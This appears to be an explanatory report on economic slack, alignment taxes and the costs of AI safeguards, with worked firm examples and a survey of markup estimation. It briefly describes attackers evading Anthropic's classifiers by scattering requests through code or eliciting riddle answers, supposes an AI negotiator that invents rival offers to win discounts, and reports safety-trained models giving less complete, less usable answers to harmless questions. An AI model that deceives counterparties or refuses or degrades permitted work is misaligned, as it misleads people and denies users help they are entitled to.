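# Measuring economic slack and when competition starts selecting AI values

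## What economic slack is and how competition can select values

Economic slack is whatever a firm or agent controls beyond what it needs to stay in business against its rivals. It matters for values because many values cost money to act on. A company that tests a product for longer than the law requires, or turns away a profitable customer on principle, has less money for growth or lower prices. It can keep doing this while it has slack, but once the slack is gone it must drop the principle or lose business to a rival that never held it. The same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence (AI), both to companies that have made costly promises about safety and to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision and may come to compete for work much as firms do.

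### Two firms and one costly value

Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, sell AI bookkeeping to small businesses. Each has $100 million of investors' capital and takes in $100 million a year. Ash requires a human accountant to check every tax filing before it goes out. The checks cost $3 million a year and save $1 million in compensation for mistakes, so the rule's net cost is $2 million, or 2% of revenue. Birch files without checking. Its total costs are $88 million a year, compared with $90 million at Ash.

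Accounting profit is revenue minus expenses. Economic profit also subtracts the return investors could get elsewhere, which in this example is 8%, or $8 million a year for each firm. Suppose new sellers arrive and push prices down by 3%.

| $ million a year | Birch | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting profit before the price cut | 12 | 10 |
| Economic profit before the price cut | 4 | 2 |
| Accounting profit after the price cut | 9 | 7 |
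| Economic profit after the price cut | 1 | −1 |

Ash will struggle to raise new money because its investors now earn 7% when they could earn 8%. It still reports a profit of $7 million, so its accounts could make the rule look safer than it is. Ash could cover the $1 million shortfall from savings for some years, or find $1 million of waste to cut elsewhere. The checks cost as much and do as much good as before, but Ash has less slack to pay for them.

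### Where the idea of slack comes from

In a 1963 book on the behaviour of firms, the economists Richard Cyert and James March defined organisational slack as the gap between an organisation's resources and the payments it must make to hold together its coalition, the people whose cooperation it depends on. Suzuki, a management researcher who studies slack and innovation, suggests that this may be the most straightforward and neutral definition. Under this definition, Ash's checks are one of many things a firm can use its slack for. It could also pay people more than they would settle for, or keep a research group that has never sold anything.

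Economists' estimates of allocative inefficiency, the income a country loses when monopolies and tariffs steer resources to the wrong uses, were tiny: 0.07% of national product for American monopoly in 1929, and at most 1% of national income for Britain's gain from joining a European free trade area. These estimates assume that every firm already makes the best use of what it buys. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, doubted this, and the shortfall is now called X-inefficiency. His best evidence came from International Labour Organization missions that advised factories in Asia and Israel. Factories often cut unit costs by more than 25% without new capital, by changing the plant layout, the handling of materials or the way they paid workers. A Burmese workshop that moulded railway brake shoes halved its unit costs. British consulting jobs raised productivity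 by an average of 53%. Some of the firms in Pakistan had gone back to their old methods when the advisers returned, which suggests that they had not lacked knowledge. Looking back on the paper in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Leibenstein put X-inefficiency at up to 30 times the size of allocative inefficiency.

These figures are for single factories, and Leibenstein admitted that nobody had shown the factories to be typical. The paper also met what Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, calls a firestorm of criticism, led by the economist George Stigler. The word "inefficiency" is open to doubt, because what looks like waste in the accounts may be an easier pace of work that people in the firm want. Whatever it is called, it is a cost that a rival could avoid and that the firm can cut before it cuts a costly value. If Ash could save a tenth of its costs through better organisation, it could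 keep its checks through a price cut much deeper than 3%. This kind of slack is called absorbed because the firm has already spent it on staff and routines. Cash in the bank is unabsorbed slack, which the firm can still use for anything.

Other writers have extended the idea well beyond firms. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson describes rich people today as having "larger buffers of wealth to cushion our mistakes", which let them live long and happily by values that do nothing for their survival. He does not expect our distant descendants to be able to do the same. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), an essay on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander goes further and uses the word to mean the absence of competition in general. He credits the term to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Alexander imagines a planet where a solar flare, once in an eon, kills every animal that lacks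 a magnetic shield. The shield raises an animal's food needs by 1%. Without slack, that difference is enough for the unshielded animals to outbreed the shielded ones between flares until almost none remain, so the next flare kills nearly the whole species.

On Alexander's second imaginary planet, an eye needs three separate mutations and is useless without all of them. Each part raises the amount of food an animal needs by another 1%. Under intense competition, no animal gets past the first part, so eyes never evolve, although an animal with complete eyes would beat all the others. Without any competition, eyes don't spread either. Slack therefore not only absorbs losses but also allows investments that look like mistakes for a long time before they bring a benefit. Ash's checks might be one of these investments, if clients take years to notice whose filings are reliable.

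Alexander's use of "slack" combines a firm's resources with the strength of the competition it faces. These can vary separately, since a rich firm can face fierce rivals and a poor one can have a captive market. Measurement is easier if they have separate names. This report uses "slack" as Cyert and March did, to mean a quantity of resources, and measures the strength of competition as "competitive exposure", the share of a seller's business that a rival could win at the next purchase by offering a better price or better performance.

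### What perfect competition takes away and what it leaves

Perfect competition is the textbook case in which many sellers offer the same product, buyers know every price, and anyone can enter the trade. As long as Birch earns an economic profit, outsiders have a reason to set up similar firms. Each new firm adds supply and lowers the price. Entry stops when a firm run like Birch earns only the 8% its capital would earn elsewhere. Birch's economic profit is then zero, though it still reports an accounting profit of $8 million a year. Ash, with the same revenue and $2 million more in costs, earns 6%.

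The argument covers only what newcomers can copy, so a firm in such a market can still have money to spare. Suppose Ash holds an old electricity contract for its data centre that saves it $2 million a year, and no newcomer can get one like it. Ash can now pay for its checks and match Birch's return. Its economic profit is still negative, because it could sell the contract for about what it saves, and economists count giving up that sale as a cost. But Ash's owners are $2 million a year better off than they would be without the contract, and they can spend that money as they choose.

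Economists call such a gain surplus, meaning what the owner of an input receives beyond the minimum they would have accepted to supply it. Owners of good land and people with rare skills receive it even in a perfectly competitive market. Skilled staff can also spend it on a value by accepting lower pay at a firm whose rules they respect. This surplus lasts as long as the input stays scarce. If anyone could get cheap electricity, Ash's contract would be worth nothing and the checks would again have to cover their own cost.

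### The argument that markets favour profit-makers

The case for expecting competition to remove costly values goes back to Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian wanted to know how economists could predict anything about firms when no firm knows enough to maximise its profit. He proposed looking at results instead of motives. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever mixture of reasoning and luck produced the result. He compared firms to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Anyone who knows where the petrol is can predict which road will still have traffic later, even though no traveller planned a route.

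A firm's survival depends on how it compares with its actual rivals. Alchian wrote that the fastest runner wins the race "even if all the competitors loaf". So if every bookkeeping firm checked its filings, the checks would endanger none of them. Ash is in trouble once a rival like Birch skips the checks. Ash's good intentions cannot protect the practice then, but a law that requires every firm to check can. Alexander's essay in Slate Star Codex emphasises such rules, from company policies to criminal codes, as the way groups maintain behaviour that no member could keep up alone.

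Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that if natural selection works among firms, it helps to justify the assumption that they maximise their returns, because that assumption sums up what a firm must do to survive. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) reviewed half a century of attempts to prove this, and the results are mixed. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson modelled firms that grow out of retained earnings, the profits they do not pay out. If prices are fixed and the technology is available to every firm, profit maximisers eventually take over the market. The result weakened when Blume and Easley let prices change with the mix of firms. A firm's profitability then depends on which other firms are in the market, the process may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

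Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found a different flaw in the argument that competition selects for profit maximisation. In their model, a firm that maximises expected profit for its owners pays out any cash above a certain level, and a long enough run of losses from that level will bankrupt it. Different rules give a firm the best odds of long survival. This is mildly good news for a holder of costly values, since a firm with a large reserve may outlast a leaner, more profitable one when times are rough. Ash won't necessarily survive, though, because the direction of selection depends on the market. Knowing that a value costs money isn't enough to tell whether competition will select against it.

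Luck makes the record even harder to interpret. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. We may therefore learn very little about an expensive principle from a firm that has kept it for a century, unless we know how many such firms started out.

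### Selection and adaptation

A value can become more or less common through selection or adaptation. In selection, its holders grow, shrink, fail or are copied at different rates from everyone else. In adaptation, existing agents give the value up or take it on. Alchian gives an example of selection without adaptation. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman truthfully says in a survey that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average surviving firm uses less labour than the average firm did before.

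Ash's rule could disappear by several routes:

- Failure. Losses eat up Ash's savings, the firm closes and the rule goes with it. This is selection.
- Slower growth. If both firms put all their accounting profit back into the business after the price cut, Birch grows by 9% a year and Ash by 7%. Ash's share shrinks without any crisis, which is selection too.
- Takeover. If Birch buys Ash and shuts it, that is selection. If a new owner keeps Ash running and cancels the checks, that is adaptation by order.
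- Imitation. Ash adapts if it copies Birch. When newcomers model themselves on Birch, or a customer runs a thousand copies of one AI agent and none of another, selection is at work.
- Pressure from investors. Blume and Easley describe how unsuccessful firms fail to raise capital and may lose what they have, which slows or kills them. Often the threat alone will change the managers' minds, and then the firm adapts.

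Adaptation can be much faster than selection. With Birch at 9% and Ash at 7%, Ash needs more than thirty years to fall to half its former size relative to Birch, while a board can cancel the checks in an afternoon. Adaptation is also more prone to error. Alchian thought that firms facing uncertainty copy whatever visibly successful firms have in common, without knowing which of those traits mattered. Ash may drop its accountants to imitate Birch even if Birch owes its success to a good sales team.

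Neither process depends on whether the value is good. Gary Becker applied much the same reasoning to employers who give up profit to discriminate, and in that case most people would want competition to eliminate the discrimination.

### Four quantities to measure

To judge whether competition has begun to work against a value, one needs four numbers.

| Quantity | Meaning | Ash after the price cut |
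|---|---|---|
| Net cost of the value | What the value costs its holder minus what it earns back through trust, customers, staff or avoided harm, as a share of revenue | About 2% |
| Slack | Resources beyond what the holder needs to stay in business against its rivals | No economic profit, so only its savings, any surplus and any waste it can cut |
| Competitive exposure | Share of its business that a rival could win at the next purchase with a better price or performance | Unknown until someone looks at its contracts and asks its clients |
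| Growth gap | Yearly growth of those without the value minus that of those who keep it | 2 percentage points, if both reinvest all their accounting profit |

The effect of a 2% net cost depends on how much slack a firm has. It will barely affect a firm whose economic profit is 20% of revenue, while a 1% disadvantage is enough to make Alexander's shielded animals die out. The net cost can also be negative, as it would be if clients paid more extra for checked filings than the checks cost. Competition would then spread the checks, and would spread them faster among firms more exposed to it.

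Slack measures only what a holder can afford. Owners may prefer dividends, so a rich firm can drop a value that it could have afforded to keep for decades. Exposure measures how much business could change hands, but not who would win it. Clients who can leave Ash for a cheaper rival can also leave Birch after a botched tax return.

The growth gap comes closest to measuring selection itself, but it takes years to appear and has other causes, such as Birch's sales team. It also misses adaptation. If Ash and every firm like it had cancelled their checks last month, there would be no firms with the checks left to compare with the rest, and so no growth gap to measure.

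## Working out what a value costs the firm or AI agent that keeps it

Nobody can observe what a firm would earn if it dropped a value it still holds, so an estimate of the net cost starts with a list of the ways the value changes the accounts. The first estimate for Ash's checks included only the cost of the checks and the compensation they save. A fuller account might look like the one below. The smaller entries are invented, and they cancel out.

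| Entry | In Ash's case | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | Accountants' pay | 3.0 |
| Lost sales | Profit on clients Ash turns away when its accountants are busy | 0.4 |
| Delay | Profit missed while new features wait for someone who can check them | 0.3 |
| Lost performance | Discounts for clients who dislike slower filing | 0.1 |
| Avoided harm | Less compensation for mistakes | −1.0 |
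| Trust | Extra profit from clients who come for the checks | −0.6 |
| Staff | Savings because careful people stay longer | −0.2 |
| Net cost | | 2.0 |

The net cost is still 2% of Ash's revenue. Lost sales count only as the profit Ash would have made on them, because Ash also saves the expense of serving the clients it turns away. A one-off cost should be spread over the years in which it brings a benefit. If the law would force Ash to check a third of its filings anyway, only the cost of checking the other two-thirds counts as a cost of keeping the value.

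Lost performance is the hardest cost to estimate. For AI systems it is part of the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance that comes from making a system behave as intended. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, measures lost performance by how much more compute the aligned model needs to match its score from before alignment. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. Calculated the same way as the first case, it should be 30%, since the model would have written one of the four answers anyway. The method only works where extra attempts help, so it doesn't work when the model refuses a customer's request regardless of how much compute the seller adds.

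Leike also counts development effort and time. His rough guess is that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so a seller with more revenue can cover it more easily. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three months once OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

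### Cost, performance and date

How much a delay hurts depends on what the rivals are competing over. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes three ways an AI system can keep up or fall behind. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready no later than they are, or only slightly later.

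In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first system to pass a certain level of ability improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In another scenario, billions of AI agents take over the economy across several decades. A delay of 100 days hardly matters there, but a small difference in price or quality can add up over the years.

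Whether a developer can afford a safety method therefore depends on the kind of race it is in. Kokotajlo guesses that training AIs to have human values would take a long time to get right but would then produce cheap, capable AIs, which suits the gradual scenario. He expects that training AIs to imitate humans and then scaling them up in stages would be ready sooner but cost more. That might work in the fast scenario, where the leading project could attract enough investment to pay the difference. He calls these judgements "mere hot takes", and the distinction between the scenarios is more useful than the guesses, because an estimator can use it to decide which rows of an account like Ash's need the most care.

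Kokotajlo also thinks the gains from sacrificing what people value may be small. If so, they would determine the outcome only under extremely intense competition on cost and performance.

### Aiming an AI and choosing what it aims at

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment taxes in another way. One kind comes from the difficulty of pointing an AI at the goal its makers chose. For example, a developer who wants good outcomes has more work to do than one who wants clicks, because good outcomes are harder to measure. The other kind comes from the content of the goal. An AI that does exactly what its makers want can still be at a disadvantage if its goal includes a rule against lying and a rival has no such rule.

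Suppose two AI agents negotiate with suppliers, and one of them will invent a competing offer to get a lower price. Better training can make the honest agent more reliably honest at less expense, but it won't get that agent the discounts the other gets by bluffing. The honest agent may make up for those discounts if suppliers learn which agent they can believe and give it better terms.

The two kinds are measured differently. A developer can estimate the first by testing a model before and after safety training. The second shows up only in deals and sales, for example when an AI company loses a contract because it refuses some government uses of its model. Almost all published figures cover only the first kind, so they can understate the total loss from keeping a value.

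### What it costs to screen conversations

The best-documented costs are those of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that read conversations with its Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked 95% of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's own summary, also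 titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that this rise was not statistically significant.

A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the older design with three newer ones.

| Design | Added compute (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
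| One classifier reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one if needed | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The first change was a response to attackers who had learned to hide a request in scattered pieces of computer code, or to have Claude answer in riddles that looked innocent without the question. A classifier that read both the question and the answer caught more of these attacks but cost 50% more to run. The researchers then put a cheap classifier in front of it, which passed on only about 10% of traffic. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

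The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the older design's overhead, not of the whole computing bill. That overhead was 23.7%, and 3.5% of it is about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That page also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The side-by-side comparison supports a much smaller fall, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

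OpenAI's compute overhead looks similar to that of Anthropic's first version. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that an internal model, which reasons about whether content breaks a written policy, has used up to 16% of total compute in some launches. That is an overhead of up to 19%, since 16 units of compute go to safety for every 84 used for the work itself. OpenAI typically begins a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. It also uses small classifiers to select which content the larger model checks.

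These percentages are shares of compute spending and still have to be converted to shares of revenue. Suppose Ash spends $20 million a year on running AI models and screens every conversation. At an overhead of 23.7%, screening costs $4.7 million, or 4.7% of revenue, which is more than twice the economic profit Ash made before the price cut. At 1%, it costs $200,000. The same safeguard would take a larger share of revenue at a company that spends most of its revenue on compute, so this calculation depends heavily on AI companies' margins.

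The $4.7 million is also a gross cost. If a bank will buy only from a supplier that screens, the profit on the bank's contract should be subtracted, as should the cost of any lawsuits that Ash avoids. Mistaking gross cost for net cost is probably the most common error in arguments about what safety costs, because engineers can measure compute but nobody measures avoided lawsuits.

Another mistake is to treat today's cost as permanent. A forecast based on the January 2025 figure of 23.7% would have overestimated the cost of screening a year later by a factor of more than twenty. Some of the saving came from newer underlying models and better software, which would have arrived without any new ideas about safety. Costs can also rise. The change that countered the new attacks made screening 50% more expensive before other changes reduced the cost, and attackers are still looking for new methods.

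### What safety training does to performance

Unlike screening, safety training changes the main model, which can make its answers worse. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested this on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Training them to be safe lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on flat refusals made the models safer than training on reasoned safe answers did, but it lowered accuracy more. *Safety Tax* describes the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, at least when developers train for reasoning first and safety second.

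Other researchers have been trying to avoid the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier attempts, such as freezing the parts of a model that its reasoning depends on, or training on shorter chains of reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, and combines several automatically checkable rewards to try to bring it to zero. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) instead presents a defence against harmful retraining that takes about four times the usual compute at each step of safety training, but the provider only has to do this once, and the model costs no more to run.

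Benchmarks can miss much of the loss from keeping a value, since ordinary test questions rarely trigger a model's safety habits. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used harmless questions that sound dangerous. It compared four open models with twins made by removing the internal signal that triggers refusals, and a third model judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. On two of the three question sets, the aligned models refused hardly more often than their twins but were still judged substantially less helpful. When both models answered, the main difference was that the aligned model's advice was less complete and less usable. A firm that counts only refusals will miss this loss, even though its customers may notice it.

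In most of the comparisons the cost was higher in other languages than in English, so the same principle may cost a firm selling in Korea more than one selling in Britain. Yoon and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3, seemed to have a low cost in some languages because its safeguards were failing to engage there. A value can seem to cost little because its holder isn't acting on it, so any comparison of costs has to hold the level of safety fixed.

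Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, expresses this condition as a formula. The effort needed to reach a fixed safety target is B = aN^α, where N is the model's size or ability, a is a constant and α determines how fast the effort grows with N. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, the share needed for safety is proportional to N^(α−1). As models grow, that share shrinks if α is below 1 and rises without limit if α is above 1. Canale reanalysed public data on small models trained to resist attacks and estimated α at 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. At 0.60, a model ten times larger needs about four times the defensive compute, so the share falls to about 40% of what it was.

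This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack on one family of small models. A second set of tests used models of up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two of the four risks had exponents below 1, but those exponents rose towards 1 at the largest sizes. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the estimated exponent was 0.89, which was too uncertain to classify. Canale makes no claim about the leading commercial models.

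### When a value pays for itself

Aligned models can also be better products. In one case from Canale's review of earlier work, training on human ratings lowered the performance of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised that of models with 13 and 52 billion. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Most of OpenAI's customers also preferred the trained models. *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes the usual assumption that an alignment tax of zero is the best possible result, and these figures support its view.

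But InstructGPT was trained to do what its users asked, and users will pay for that. Leike's counterexample is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though they also differed in other ways.

How much of a value's cost a firm can recover from its customers depends heavily on whom the value protects. Parents pay extra for safer baby products because the child is their own. But buyers may not care enough even when they are the ones protected. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of its buyers took them. A classifier that stops someone from making a chemical weapon mostly protects strangers, so the customer who pays for the compute gets little direct benefit. The firm has to recover the cost by improving its reputation, attracting and keeping staff, avoiding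 lawsuits or meeting the demands of large buyers.

Economists have used share prices to estimate the net financial effect of keeping a value at ordinary companies. Comparing responsible firms with others proves little, since rich firms can afford more principles. Flammer (2015), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, compared companies where shareholder proposals on social responsibility narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. The outcome of such a vote is close to chance, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. Companies where the proposal passed gained about 0.92% in share value on the day of the vote, after allowing for market movements, and later had better accounting results. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of ESG on financial performance*, applied the method to votes from 2006 to 2018 and found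 a gain of 1.22%. Share prices reflect both expected costs and expected benefits, so these gains suggest that the benefits of the value exceed its costs.

The result has not held up well. Berkovitch, King and Valentini (2026), in *Does CSR Improve Financial Performance?*, re-examined the samples of three close-vote studies over a longer period and replaced the earlier assumption of a simple majority with each company's actual rule for passing a proposal. They found no consistent positive or negative reaction from investors. Very few proposals come close to passing, so a handful of companies can determine the result. King (2024), in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?*, had already failed to replicate an influential 2014 study that reported higher returns at sustainable firms.

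The evidence from close votes now looks too weak to show whether social responsibility helps or hurts firms financially on average. It also covers only proposals that about half the shareholders supported, and a principle expensive enough to threaten the company would seldom get that much support.

Rivals can also change the net cost of keeping a value. *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, by Cao, Liang and Zhan, used close votes on social responsibility proposals and found that competitors adopted similar practices after a proposal passed. The competitors that would find it hardest to catch up lost share value around the vote. This result rests on the same kind of small sample. If it is right, the first firm to hold a value that attracts customers will lose part of its advantage as others copy it. Ash's $600,000 from clients who come for the checks would shrink once Birch began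 checking too.

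## Measuring how much slack a firm has

Whether Ash can bear a net cost of 2% depends on how much slack it has. Its accounts have no line for slack, so an estimator has to infer it from numbers companies publish for other reasons. Suppose that before the price cut Ash has 100,000 clients who each pay $1,000 a year, and that its accounts look like this.

| Ash before the price cut | $ million a year |
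|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Cost of goods sold (computing, accountants, client support) | 40 |
| Development, sales and administration | 50 |
| Operating profit | 10 |
| Return its investors could get elsewhere | 8 |
| Economic profit | 2 |

### Margins and return on capital

Gross margin is revenue minus the cost of goods sold, divided by revenue. Ash's is 60%, and anyone can calculate it from an annual report. It measures slack poorly because it leaves out the $50 million Ash spends on building and selling the product. After the 3% price cut, gross margin would only fall to 59%, even though Ash's investors would earn less than they could elsewhere.

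Operating margin, also taken from the annual report, is operating profit divided by revenue. For Ash it is 10% before the price cut and 7% after. Operating margin still leaves out the return that investors require. It also counts most development spending in the year the firm pays for it, so a firm building software that it expects to sell for ten years looks poorer than it is.

Subtracting the cost of capital from the return on capital accounts for the return investors require. On Ash's $100 million of capital, the difference is 2 percentage points before the price cut and −1 after it. This difference is economic profit expressed as a rate, and in principle it is the best measure of slack from current earnings. In practice, Basu (2019) warns in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?* that economic profits are "notoriously hard to calculate". Calculating them requires the market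 value of everything the firm owns, a safe interest rate, a risk premium, and the rate at which each kind of asset loses value. Basu cites estimates that business buildings lose 2–3% of their value a year and office computers lose 31%.

Suppose Ash owns $20 million of computers and its accounts write them off evenly over five years, at $4 million a year. If the computers actually lose 31% of their value in the first year, that year's cost is $6.2 million, and the $2.2 million difference is more than Ash's economic profit. Leaving capital off the balance sheet also overstates economic profit. If Ash has also built up $50 million of software and data that its accounts do not list, and spends just enough each year to keep them current, its investors have $150 million in the firm and need $12 million a year, but they get $10 million.

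Economists face the same problem with whole economies. Basu reports Simcha Barkai's calculation that economic profit in the United States rose from 2.2% of value added in 1984 to 15.7% in 2014. But Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that the income left after wages and the estimated cost of capital was also high in the 1960s, before most of the usual explanations for market power apply. They suspect economists are mismeasuring the cost of capital.

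### Price and marginal cost

The Lerner index is price minus marginal cost, divided by price, where marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. The index is zero under perfect competition. If Ash charges $1,000 and one more client costs it $300 in computing and accountants' time, the index is (1,000 − 300)/1,000, or 0.7. The markup conveys the same information as price divided by marginal cost, which is 3.33 for Ash.

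Accounts don't record marginal cost. Some of Ash's cost of goods sold, such as the cost of computers it has already reserved, would stay the same if a client left. Analysts often use average cost instead, but it equals marginal cost only if the firm has no fixed costs and each extra unit costs the same.

Even a correct markup need not mean slack. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, set out the relation:

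returns to scale ÷ markup = 1 − economic profit as a share of revenue

Returns to scale here means average cost divided by marginal cost. If the return to investors counts as a cost, Ash's average cost is $980 per client, and its returns to scale are 980/300, or 3.27. Dividing that by the markup of 3.33 gives 0.98, which leaves an economic profit of 2%. Ash charges more than three times its marginal cost, but nearly all of the difference covers fixed costs.

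To get markups for thousands of firms at once, economists use a shortcut that Robert Hall introduced in the 1980s:

markup = output elasticity of an input ÷ that input's share of revenue

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of an input and changes nothing else. Suppose a bakery gets 0.8% more bread from 1% more flour and labour, and spends 64% of its revenue on them. Its markup is the elasticity divided by that revenue share, 0.8/0.64, or 1.25. Under perfect competition the elasticity and the share would be equal, because the bakery would keep buying flour and labour until the last dollar spent brought in a dollar of revenue. A bakery with market power stops sooner, since selling more would lower its price.

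The method uses data from company accounts or industrial censuses and doesn't require a theory of how firms compete. But researchers can't observe the elasticity, so they have to estimate it. Fernald and colleagues call the resulting markup a residual because it includes any errors in the estimate or the data.

### The dispute over American markups

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) applied this method to American listed companies from 1955 to 2016. The average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, but the median did not change. A minority of firms with very high markups produced the rise, partly by raising their markups further and partly by taking sales from other firms. Overheads grew from 15% to 21% of total costs, but the average profit rate also grew, from about 1% of sales to 8%. If these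 figures are right, some large firms have gained a lot of slack since 1980, while the typical firm has gained little or none.

Basu checked an earlier version, which put returns to scale at about 1.05, against the relation between markups and profit. With a markup of 1.61, economic profit would be 1 − 1.05/1.61, or about 35% of sales. Firms' sales add up to about twice GDP, so profit would be about 70% of GDP. Labour already receives almost 60%, so the two together would exceed GDP. The 8% profit rate would fit a markup of 1.61 only if returns to scale were about 1.48. Basu's calculation treats the average firm as typical, and he asks for the same calculation firm by firm.

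Traina (2018), in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?*, traced the rise in markups to the choice of which costs to count as varying with output. De Loecker and colleagues had used the cost of goods sold. Traina added marketing and management, which grew from about 12% of firms' operating expenses in 1950 to 22%. With these costs included, the markup was just under 1.10 at the start of the 1980s and about 1.15 both in 1950 and at the end of the data. This correction is valid only if marketing and management costs vary with output rather than being fixed overheads. Traina repeated the estimate with a three-year production period, which gives fixed costs more time to adjust, and got almost the same result.

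Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Some unpleasant markup arithmetic*, doubt that the method can work at all with company accounts, which report revenue, not units sold. Suppose the bakery has to cut its price to sell more, so that 0.8% more bread brings in only 0.64% more revenue. A researcher with only the revenue figures will divide 0.64 by 0.64 and get a markup of 1, when the true one is 1.25. Bond and colleagues prove that the calculation gives 1 whatever the true markup is, because a profit-maximising firm expands until extra revenue equals extra cost. They attribute published estimates other than 1 to other biases. De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti (2026), in *The hitchhiker's guide to markup estimation*, agree that accounts cannot give the average level of markups, but conclude from theory, simulations and data on actual prices that accounts can still show trends and differences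 between firms.

That helps the case for a large rise only if the data are complete. In a comment on the 2020 paper, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) report that its code dropped 27% of the observations, mostly from firms that did not list selling and administrative expenses separately. Ford and Citigroup, for example, have not always listed them separately. The dropped observations tended to have lower markups, and the difference grew over time. With them restored and finance left out, the average markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

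Benkard and colleagues exclude financial firms because the database counts their interest income as sales but usually omits the interest they pay. Measured this way, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2130% in 2016. De Loecker and colleagues replied in 2025 that outliers among drug companies had produced the new result. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and got nearly the same figures.

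Other choices matter as much. In an earlier version of their review, Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) collected cases in which researchers got different trends from the same data.

| American data | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1970–2010 | Labour as the input: markups up 90% | Materials as the input: markups down 50% |
| Manufacturing plants, 1977–2012 | Broad industry groups: 1.3 to 1.6 | Narrow industry groups: 1.0 to 0.99 |
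| Listed companies, 1961–2018 | New technology helps all inputs equally: 1.30 to 1.50 | New technology can favour labour: 1.25 to 1.30 |

De Loecker and Eeckhout still maintain, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, that markups and profit rates have risen since 1980. Mastantuno (2024), in *Revisiting the Cost Accounting Approach*, also finds a rise, using a simpler method based on recorded costs. The average markup has probably gone up a little, but the 1.61 figure is too doubtful to base any estimate of slack on. The shift of sales towards firms with high markups is better supported, since Benkard and colleagues found it too. They also found that markups within existing firms had fallen on average.

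### Boone's indicator

If markups fall within firms while sales shift to high-markup firms, that could be a sign of fiercer competition. For example, a market might have one firm that makes each unit for $60 and another that makes it for $90.

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $95 |
| Units sold by the $60 firm | 50 | 90 |
| Units sold by the $90 firm | 50 | 10 |
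| Profit of the $60 firm | $2,000 | $3,150 |
| Profit of the $90 firm | $500 | $50 |
| Average margin, weighted by sales | 25% | 34% |
| Boone's indicator | 3.4 | 10.2 |

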